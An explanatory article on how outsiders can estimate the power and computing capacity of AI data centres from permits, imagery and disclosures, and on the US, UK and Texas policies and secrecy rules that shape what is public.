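# Verifying AI data-centre capacity from public evidence when facilities are secret

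## What data-centre capacity means and how it is counted

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run artificial-intelligence systems. Its capacity limits how much of that work its owner can do. People quote capacity in megawatts of electricity, numbers of chips or operations per second, and rarely state the assumptions needed to convert one into another. Governments and companies use these figures to justify very large spending, yet public statistics are thin even where nobody is hiding anything. In November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a yearly survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, saying that no existing source comprehensively measures what data centres consume. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency would publish the answers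 only in aggregate, so the survey would not settle a dispute about a particular site.

Governments and companies also keep information about data centres secret deliberately. A government may classify a facility, which makes some or all information about it secret by law. It may also treat data centres as critical infrastructure, meaning assets essential to security or the economy, and exempt details about them from disclosure to protect them. Companies withhold figures for commercial reasons, sometimes through nondisclosure agreements with public officials. A bill now before the US Congress would oblige companies to report such figures, according to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*.

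### What stands on the site

Most of the chips that do the computing in an AI data centre are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and operators stack the servers in racks a little over two metres tall. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, one Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

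Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Outside, either an air-cooled chiller blows air over refrigeration coils or a cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate. This equipment is bulky and usually has to stand in the open, where it can be seen from above.

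A data centre gets its power from the grid through a substation, from generators on the site (behind-the-meter power), or from both. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Backup generators, typically diesel, cover interruptions. Plans for one of the data centres Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 backup generators.

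The boundary of a data centre is partly a matter of convention. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that some analysts count only facilities that fill whole buildings and leave out server rooms inside other premises. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the EIA's proposed definition covers a separate building or a clearly marked-off area for computing equipment, together with its backup power and cooling, as well as a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that have the same hardware owner or facility operator, using less than 10 kilometres apart as a rule of thumb. Two lists can therefore give different capacities for "a data centre" even when their data on each building match.

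### IT power, facility power and PUE

IT power is the electrical power, in megawatts, that a data centre's computing equipment can draw. It covers the servers, the switches that connect them and the machines that manage them. Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling, lighting and conversion losses.

A data centre draws much more power than its chips do. For a site at full load with Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI estimates that each watt at the GPU requires 1.53 watts at the server. The rest of the computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses multiply it again by 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt at the GPU, so the GPUs receive about 41% of the electricity.

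Operators usually report the last of these steps as power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), defines PUE as the energy a data centre consumes over twelve continuous months divided by the energy its computing equipment consumes over the same period. A PUE of 1.10 means cooling and everything else add 10% to the computing equipment's energy use. A planned site can have only a "designed PUE", a projection from its design targets.

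Capacity concerns the most power a site can need at one moment, so analysts use a peak PUE, which is facility power divided by IT power, both at their maximum. Ordinary PUE averages energy over all seasons, which hides the extra cooling needed on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets peak PUE at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence about the site suggests a different value. Annual figures are lower. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates an average of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024. Using an annual figure instead of the peak ratio will probably understate the power supply a site needs.

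The default values are a weak point because PUE varies with local weather, the load on the equipment and the amount of spare plant. For this reason, ISO/IEC rule out using PUE to compare different data centres. An outsider studying a secretive site still has little choice but to borrow a ratio from other sites. Epoch AI lists 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power for the 96 data centres in its database, a ratio of about 1.3. This ratio does not independently confirm the defaults, because Epoch uses them to calculate facility power from IT power.

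### From megawatts to computation

Three formulas connect the electricity supply to the amount of computing:

- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including server and network overhead
- Computing capacity = number of chips × operations per second per chip

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power, filled only with Nvidia H100s, the standard AI GPUs of 2023 and 2024, would hold roughly 69,000 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, but the servers and network also use power. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100 server, which holds eight chips, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for switches and other equipment outside the servers raises this to about 1.45 kilowatts, and dividing 100,000 kilowatts by that figure gives the chip count. The site's facility power would be 120 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.2 and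 140 megawatts at 1.4.

The last step is to multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format that most leading training runs are thought to use. The chip reaches that speed only with "sparsity", a mode in which it skips part of the arithmetic. Most AI work does not use this mode, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. The 69,000 chips then have a combined peak of about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

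Sites contain different chips, and their capacity in operations per second is an awkwardly large number. Analysts therefore use the H100-equivalent, a unit of AI computing capacity equal to the peak 8-bit performance of one H100. To convert another chip to this unit, they divide its peak 8-bit speed by 1,979 trillion operations per second. The result is a theoretical maximum based on data sheets, and software running on the chips will achieve less.

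The estimate of 69,000 chips is uncertain because the server figure is a maximum and the 1.14 comes from expert advice and from Nvidia's reference design for a later server, the GB200 NVL72. If the overhead inside the server also came from that design, instead of the H100's data sheet, the estimate would be about 82,000 chips, a fifth more. The meaning of "100 megawatts" matters even more. Smith and colleagues explain that "power capacity" can refer either to the computing load a facility can serve or to the grid connection its developer has requested, which covers the whole facility plus a design margin. If the 100 megawatts were facility power, the site would hold about 57,000 chips at a peak PUE of 1.2 and about 49,000 at 1.4. It would hold even fewer if the 100 megawatts were a requested connection.

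Chip type makes the largest difference. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest in Epoch AI's database by IT power, with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with 946. But Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000. That is about 1,180 per megawatt at Colossus 2 and 790 at New Carlisle, compared with 690 in the H100 example. Megawatts are therefore a poor measure of computing capacity unless the chips are known. Outsiders often can't identify the chips directly, in which case Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened.

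If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, the calculation can be done in reverse, multiplying that number by the power per chip to get the IT power. Epoch trusts this more than its usual method of estimating IT power from the cooling equipment visible in images, but companies seldom publish their chip counts.

### Announced, permitted, built and operating capacity

All these units can describe a data centre that exists, is under construction or will never open. Four kinds of capacity need to be distinguished from one another and from use.

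| | What it is | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | What a sponsor says the site will have | Press releases, company filings, executives' posts |
| Permitted capacity | What an authority has allowed | Building, air-quality and water permits |
| Built capacity | What stands on the site | Satellite and aerial images of halls, cooling units and substations |
| Operating capacity | What is switched on | Thermal images, drone video, electricity and water records |
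| Use | Who runs what on the chips | Contracts and customers' statements, where they are public |

Announcements are the easiest evidence to find but the least binding. Large sites open in stages over months or years, and sponsors often quote the final size without dating the stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that Meta's Hyperion site would have 5 million H100-equivalents on completion. The first phase was likely to open only in January 2028, and the completion date was unclear. Some projects have no firm prospect of being built. Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026) describes measures to weed out speculative proposals, including special electricity tariffs for very large customers.

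A permit carries more weight because the developer has committed to specific details before an authority. Air-quality permits are especially informative. They are required because diesel generators pollute, and they list how many generators a site may have and how powerful each one is. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but Epoch AI cautions that it is increasingly common for the largest AI sites to have much less, in which case equating the two would underestimate the site. Permits also record a developer's plans at one date, and those plans can change. Crusoe cut its Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

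Images can show that a building exists, but they are weaker evidence that it is operating. Epoch AI uses newly installed cooling equipment to estimate how much IT power a site is using, with wide error bars, although the equipment only limits how much the site could use. Chillers may be in place before the servers arrive, so Epoch sometimes adds drone video and thermal images to establish when a site has started up. Scheduled capacity can also differ considerably from operating capacity. In November 2025, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a quarter more than the 1.1 million it now lists.

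Operating capacity also differs from the electricity a site consumes. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's average draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Smith and colleagues put the average use of requested grid connections at around 50%, but note that the documentation is poor. The two percentages are compatible because a grid connection includes margins that the site's own capacity leaves out. In one of the Berkeley scenarios, annual US consumption in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours with exactly the same equipment installed, because the AI servers are busier and draw more power when idle. An electricity bill can therefore be used to confirm that a site is running, but not to work out its size without other evidence.

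What the chips are used for is the hardest thing to observe. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' requests (inference), and the building looks the same in each case. Smith and colleagues assume in their national model that training took about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030, but these averages cannot show how any single hall is used. Knowing who owns a data centre does not identify its user either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon. The arrangement for a given data centre is often secret, so Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it they use, even when its estimate of the hardware is good.

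## Why governments and companies call data centres strategic assets

Governments and companies give four main reasons for calling data centres strategic assets. Armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI computing. A country with more of it may keep its lead over a rival. Building and using data centres may make the economy grow, and having them at home reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. A single announcement often gives all four reasons, but each needs different evidence. The military argument depends on who uses a site, while the rivalry argument depends on the total operating capacity of two countries. Any economic growth should appear in national statistics. Independence depends on who controls the site and who makes its equipment.

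### What US policy offers developers

Two US presidents signed orders in 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centres, and only the second is still in force. In *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), signed in January, President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, that companies could lease for "frontier" data centres, meaning ones able to develop models about as good as the best of their day. Companies had to pay for the infrastructure, and new clean power had to match their demand. President Trump revoked that order in July through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), according to the US Code notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

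In the July order, Trump told the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support for "qualifying projects", possibly including loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. Agencies must look for existing exemptions from detailed environmental review that could cover these projects, and the Environmental Protection Agency must help speed up permits. The Interior and Energy departments are to offer federal land, and the Defense Department may lease out land on military bases. Federal money that covers less than half of a project's cost is presumed not to trigger an environmental review on its own.

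The administration published its AI Action Plan on the same day. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies but does not change the law. Its text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), repeats the calls for federal land and faster permits and adds proposals on military computing and exports.

A year later the land policy had produced specific projects. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) reported plans for a campus at the Energy Department's former uranium enrichment site in Paducah. In South Carolina, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at its Savannah River complex. The plan includes 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). That figure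 is announced capacity, and Amentum was only starting to negotiate its lease. Officials also hope that using federal land will help them overcome growing local opposition, according to a news summary, SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

### Military and intelligence need

Biden argued that AI was becoming more relevant to logistics, military capabilities, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and that building it in the United States would help keep powerful systems away from adversaries. The Trump administration similarly argues in its Action Plan that AI is good at processing raw intelligence, so agencies will probably run it on some of their most sensitive data, in data centres that must withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The plan also recommends that the Defense Department sign agreements with cloud companies for priority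 access to computing in a national emergency. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump told agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard the data centres behind their best models.

Developers who fit this argument can get leases on military land, closer cooperation with agencies and help protecting their sites. An outsider could check whether the government has issued its planned standards for high-security data centres, and perhaps whether the Defense Department has signed any priority-access agreements. Neither the Action Plan nor the July order gives a figure for the military's computing needs, so nobody can compare them with the capacity under construction.

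Critics can fairly object that the security argument covers much ordinary commercial demand. Under the Federal Register text of the July order, a project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The order also defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so practically every such project qualifies by size alone. A data centre project that only answered consumers' chatbot questions would therefore have the same status as one that served an intelligence agency.

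One reply is that the military could draw on commercial data centres in a war. The priority-access agreements exist for this purpose, and the argument is reasonable where a site has one. But the site's military value then depends on a contract that outsiders may never see.

British ministers designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a status that can bring exemptions from disclosure. According to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the designation covers commercial cloud companies that supply "ordinary services like iCloud", because many people depend on these services. The CrowdStrike software failure earlier that summer had disrupted 60% of family doctors' practices.

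In return, British operators get a team of senior officials who watch for threats, priority access to security agencies and coordinated help from the emergency services. The designation did not come with land, subsidies or faster planning decisions. The designation is a good reason to protect the data centres that hospitals and banks already use, but a weaker reason to build more, unless the new sites would back up the old ones.

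### A lead over rivals

Rivalry with China is the most prominent argument in the Trump administration's policy. The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". An earlier Trump order, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" that dominance. The reason, according to the White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits from them.

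Companies use the same argument. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their programme of US data centres, and promised that it would secure American leadership in AI. In July 2025, Anthropic argued that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electrical capacity by 2028 to keep the country's lead, and asked for faster permits.

Some of these claims are specific enough to check. The administration states that the United States leads the world in data-centre construction, and that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Electricity statistics can help check the second claim. Checking the first requires comparable totals for both countries, and any Chinese site missing from the count would make the American lead look larger than it is. The idea that the largest ecosystem sets global standards is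 too vague to test with capacity figures.

The rivalry argument has also led the administration towards conflicting policies. Its Action Plan recommends exporting American hardware and software to allies so that they do not turn to rivals. But in November 2026, Trump announced a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them". *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that there was no information on how the tax would work and that Trump indicated he had not discussed it with White House officials. Amazon had recently announced an €18 billion investment in Germany, partly for data centres, and Google had committed €13 billion to Finland.

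A new export rule that took effect the day before Trump's announcement gives American companies an advantage abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but the rule exempts shipments to qualifying users headquartered in the United States. It also restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies. A qualifying American company building in Malaysia would therefore get chips more easily than its foreign competitors, but it would also be taxed for building there.

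A race also gives governments and companies a reason to quote large totals. Governments can present them as proof of a lead, and companies can use them to attract tenants, lenders and political support. Outside money matters more than it used to. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that annual capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

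Companies can answer the suspicion that their totals are inflated by pointing to their spending, which appears in their audited accounts. This spending is strong evidence of a very large build-out, but it does not support any particular announcement about a site. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion allows a rough check of announcements. At that price, the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners promised for Stargate would pay for about 12 gigawatts. OpenAI's stated target was 10 gigawatts, so the two figures are at least compatible. The $100 billion for Paducah would pay for about 2.4 gigawatts. This check can identify a sponsor whose dollars and megawatts do not match, but evidence from the site is needed to find out whether the capacity will exist.

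National forecasts need similar care. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. That is more than nine times the facility power of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, which does not cover every data centre. Much of the capacity in the rivalry argument is therefore only projected, and a country cannot yet train or run models on it.

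### Economic growth

Sponsors make their most specific promises about jobs and investment. On the day Britain designated data centres as critical infrastructure, ministers welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire. They said it would directly create over 700 local jobs and "support" 13,740 data and technology jobs across the country. Anyone can eventually check the local figure against the number of staff employed there, but the national figure depends on assumptions about which jobs elsewhere exist because of the data centre. Lennighan (2024), in *UK classes data centres as critical infrastructure as investment grows*, objected that the project was unlikely to open soon and had little to do with the designation.

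In *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the Department of Energy promises about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones in Kentucky, so most of the jobs would end with construction. If these figures are for the $100 billion Paducah campus, as the date and location suggest, the investment is roughly $170 million per permanent job.

Companies have made much larger claims about the national economy. OpenAI told the White House's science office in October 2025 that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to US GDP over three years. The company asked the government to expand a 35% tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres and servers.

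The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that data-centre building so far has had a much smaller effect. He counted spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending started in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, which add nothing to US GDP, leaving about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. He then put the spending into the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, in which interest rates rise in response to extra demand and reduce other investment, such as housing.

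As a result, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the building boom, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage point lower. The 0.3% is the total gain over more than two years. The rise in AI companies' share prices had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the building and stock-market booms raised GDP by about 0.6%, but a fall in share prices could reverse much of that.

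OpenAI's claim looks very ambitious beside these numbers. Furman puts total spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, so $1 trillion is about 3% of a year's GDP. Even if American companies made everything that money bought, each dollar would have to generate more than $1.60 of output to reach 5% of GDP. The claim must therefore depend largely on how people use the computing after the data centres open.

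Furman's 2026 estimate is a better test of whether building data centres makes the country richer than his earlier calculation, which seems to point the other way. The 2026 estimate subtracts imports and compares the economy with one that had no boom. In the earlier calculation, reported by Fortune (2025), investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That share includes equipment and software outside data centres, counts imported equipment in full, and does not show what would have happened without the boom. Furman warned that the economy would probably still have grown, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

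Furman's figure is still one estimate from one model. For S&P Global, Panday and Gruenwald estimated that data centres and related high-tech activity had made US GDP about 0.5 percentage point larger by the second quarter of 2025. They used a different earlier trend and a broader definition that included software, research and power construction. Furman's figure would also change with his assumptions. It would be lower if the import share were higher, which he thinks trade data may support. If spending kept growing by another half a percent of GDP each year, the effect would reach about 0.7% by the end of 2028. The effect could also be small nationally but large locally, since 8,000 construction jobs would matter a great deal around Paducah.

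The best reply to Furman is that he left out productivity. The main benefit of data centres may come when AI helps other businesses produce more. Furman excluded this effect deliberately and describes the signs of it so far as "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. The growth argument may prove right, but for now it is mostly a forecast about how data centres will be used, which capacity figures can't confirm.

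### Independence from foreign suppliers

The imports that limit the effect on GDP also complicate the argument about independence. Biden wanted to stop the United States from "becoming dependent on other countries' infrastructure" for powerful AI, and data centres on American soil help with that. But Furman assumes that about 90% of the spending on computers goes abroad, so a country can host, own and run a data centre and still depend on foreign factories for nearly all the computers inside.

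The Trump administration has responded by supporting suppliers as well. The July order extends its benefits to projects that make chips, turbines, transformers and networking equipment for data centres. In the Action Plan, the administration also calls for American computing products and for keeping adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure. Progress is fairly easy to check because trade statistics would show a falling import share.

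The European Union has less of the supply chain. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. The aim was to let European companies and researchers train large models in Europe. The chip count is useful because it implies a minimum size for each site. With H100s, each would need about 145 megawatts of IT power, and newer chips generally draw more. Sites filled with American-designed chips would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies but not on foreign chip suppliers.

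China's "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, is more about using resources efficiently. It directs computing work from the crowded east to hubs in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. The government set targets for power usage effectiveness (PUE) of below 1.25 in the eastern hubs and below 1.2 in the western ones. Outsiders would need meter readings from inside the sites to check whether the sites meet these targets.

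Gulf governments want domestic AI computing as part of their plans to depend less on oil, but they need American permission to get the chips. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including a planned 1-gigawatt Stargate site with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 export rule restored licence requirements for groups of countries that have included the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The US government can therefore still decide how much of the announced capacity uses American chips.

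## What is kept secret, under which rules, and why

A government that treats data centres as strategic assets has a reason to hide details about them. In the United States, four legal grounds account for most of the secrecy. For commercial sites, the usual obstacles are exemptions in open-records laws and contracts that developers ask local officials to sign, while classification accounts for little of what is withheld.

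| Legal ground | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government information whose release could damage national security | Authorised federal officials |
| Infrastructure protection | Details that could help someone attack essential systems | The agency that has the records, subject to review |
| Trade secrets | Business information that a company keeps private | The agency, usually after hearing from the company, subject to review |
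| Nondisclosure agreement | Whatever the contract treats as confidential | The developer and the official who sign it |

### Classification and freedom-of-information exemptions

The main US rules on classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if the official can describe how its release would damage national security. Plans for an intelligence agency's own data centre could easily qualify, but a cloud company's plans for a commercial site normally could not, because they belong to the company. If an agency rents computing in a commercial building for secret work, the contract and the work may be classified while the building permits remain public.

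The federal Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies, with nine exemptions. One covers classified information. Another covers information made confidential by a separate law, such as the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which protects security information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. Federal energy regulators can also withhold engineering details of the power system that would help someone plan an attack. Their rule does not cover information that only gives a facility's general location, which is the kind at issue in Texas.

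The exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information could cover the price a company pays for electricity, the design of its cooling system or the number of chips it has ordered. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, when it ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. They can instead show that they normally keep the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

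Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has comparable exemptions for national security and commercial interests. An authority can use them only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

States, counties and utilities hold most of the paperwork for a commercial data centre in the United States, so state law, rather than the federal exemptions, usually determines what an outsider can read. *Where to find information about data centers in Texas* (Méndez, Goldenstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the available records vary from place to place, depending on whether a developer wants tax breaks, rezoning or special permits, and on where the site will get its power and water. A project that needs few approvals can leave few public records even if nobody has decided to hide it.

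### The Texas lawsuits

A Texas agency that wants to withhold records normally has to ask the attorney general's office for a ruling, and it can sue if it loses. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has sued the office twice over records of large computing sites. Both lawsuits concern the Texas Homeland Security Act, which makes records confidential if they identify "technical details of particular vulnerabilities of critical infrastructure" to terrorism.

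The Texas Attorney General has read that phrase narrowly. A record is not confidential merely because it relates to an agency's security concerns, and the Attorney General has warned agencies against simply reciting the Act's key terms. Agencies can succeed with a more specific argument. For example, the Attorney General required a state commission to withhold map files and coordinates for electricity transmission after the Lower Colorado River Authority, a public power and water supplier, argued that releasing them could expose the system to attack.

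The first lawsuit concerned cryptocurrency mines, large halls of computers that earn digital currency by solving puzzles. A 2023 state law made mines with a load above 75 megawatts register with the Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* requires them to report their location, owners, form of business and electricity demand every year. Journalists asked for the registrations, and the commission refused. On 15 May 2025 the attorney general's office largely sided with the journalists, finding that the commission had "failed to demonstrate" that the records met the Act's test.

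The commission sued in June 2025. It argued that terrorists could use the information to attack the grid by manipulating the supply of reliable electricity, according to Straight Arrow News, whose reporter was among those requesting the records and is named in the suit. The concern has some basis, because mines use a great deal of power and can shut off abruptly, and the grid operator must keep supply and demand in balance. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, saw some "credence" in the argument but still favoured publication. He and the energy economist Ed Hirs both pointed out that data on power plants, which are plainly critical infrastructure, are already public.

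The second lawsuit, filed on 5 October 2026, concerns a wider survey. In 2025 the legislature told the commission to collect water and energy figures from data centres as well as mines, but many operators did not fully comply. *PUC sues Paxton’s office over release of data center records* (Martinez and Goldenstein, 2026) reports that the commission wants to withhold only the county where each facility stands and its regional water-planning area.

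The commission argues that these two facts become sensitive when combined with the other survey answers, which cover electricity demand and consumption, projected peak demand, water use and sources, cooling technology, and the utilities and infrastructure that serve each site.

Neither lawsuit appears to have led to a reported judgment by early December 2026. Martinez and Goldenstein describe the October suit as a test of whether officials can withhold data-centre locations under the Act, which suggests that the cryptocurrency case had not settled that question.

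### When harmless facts become sensitive together

The commission is right that separate facts can reveal more when combined. Suppose one line of the survey describes a site with a peak demand of 300 megawatts, a particular cooling system and a single water source. That description could fit several sites, but if the line also gave the county, a reader might match it to a project in the local newspaper and learn what that building depends on. An attacker could compare sites this way and choose the one whose loss would do the most damage. Outsiders who estimate capacity use much the same method, so a ruling for the commission would also make their work harder.

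US security officials use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, and the federal classification rules accept a version of it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals an additional connection that the separate facts do not. If an agency did not have to name that connection, it could use the theory to withhold nearly anything, because almost any fact becomes more useful when combined with others.

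In the Texas case, the additional connection would be between a particular building and its power and water supply. Withholding the county might not hide that connection. If the commission released the name of the utility serving a site, a reader could often narrow down the location anyway, because many Texas utilities serve only a few counties. Withholding the county would also make the survey much less useful for its original purpose. A large water user may be a serious problem in one river basin and a minor one in another, so local planners cannot do much with a figure that has no location.

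The commission could release part of the information, for example by publishing county totals wherever a county has several facilities and withholding any total that would expose a single site. Statistical agencies routinely protect businesses this way. Outsiders would not see figures for individual sites, but they could still check whether their own estimates added up to a plausible total for the county.

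The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, has also treated the county as safe to publish. It has been surveying proposed data centres since September 2026, on the governor's orders. Foxhall (2026), in *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*, reports that ERCOT wants to publish their water use, electricity demand and noise levels. After developers raised security concerns, ERCOT said on 3 December that it would publish counties instead of exact coordinates, and only with each developer's consent.

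Developers of only six of the 433 projects had consented by then, according to *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are* (Skinner, 2026). ERCOT extended the deadline for consent to 15 December and will probably publish the results in January 2027. ERCOT regards naming the county as a compromise that answers the security concerns, but the commission is asking a court to rule that even the county is too sensitive to release. Many of the locations are not secret. By June 2026, Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026) had identified at least 248 planned projects in the state in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they’re going*.

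### Nondisclosure agreements with local officials

Nondisclosure agreements can keep a project out of public view long before anyone requests a record. In these contracts, an official promises a developer not to reveal certain information, usually in return for learning about the project. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia cases. NPR describes the cases as projects, while the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* describes them as localities. Either way, the practice is normal in Virginia, which has the best-known cluster of data centres.

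*Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Michigan Public, August 2026), an NPR investigation, covers one project in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. Members of the state's economic development agency began signing nondisclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the local board that negotiated the deal also signed. The agreements used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel".

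The board approved the project on 23 April 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May, about 17 months after the first agreements. Until then, the public had no official figure for its size, which is 300 megawatts in the first phase. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives cited an environmental study that found negligible effects, but acknowledged they would not release it.

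Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that securities law was the main reason for the agreements. The company's shares trade publicly, and a planned campus could affect their price. An official who knew about it and bought shares might break insider-trading rules without realising it, so the agreement protects officials as well as the company. Cummins also admitted that the practice "just feels sneaky to people".

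The insider-trading argument is a fair reason to control information for a short time. It is a weaker reason to keep residents uninformed until after the vote, because the plan would no longer be inside information once it was published. Until then, a written warning not to trade could protect officials. Securities law also does not explain why an environmental study should stay private after the announcement.

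Developers also worry about competition. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that land prices can change if people learn that a certain company is interested in a site (Huangpu, 2026, *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*). Rivals could also infer the company's business plan. This argument is strong while a developer is buying land but much weaker afterwards. Diorio suggested limiting how long secrecy agreements last or which topics they cover, but opposed a complete ban.

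Larry Padora, chair of the county board in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed a confidentiality agreement about a site there. He said the only confidential thing he learned was that Amazon would use the site, and that everybody knew this once Amazon had bought the property and the deed was on record. The county's lawyer had told the company that the agreement was pointless because the state's open-records law would still apply.

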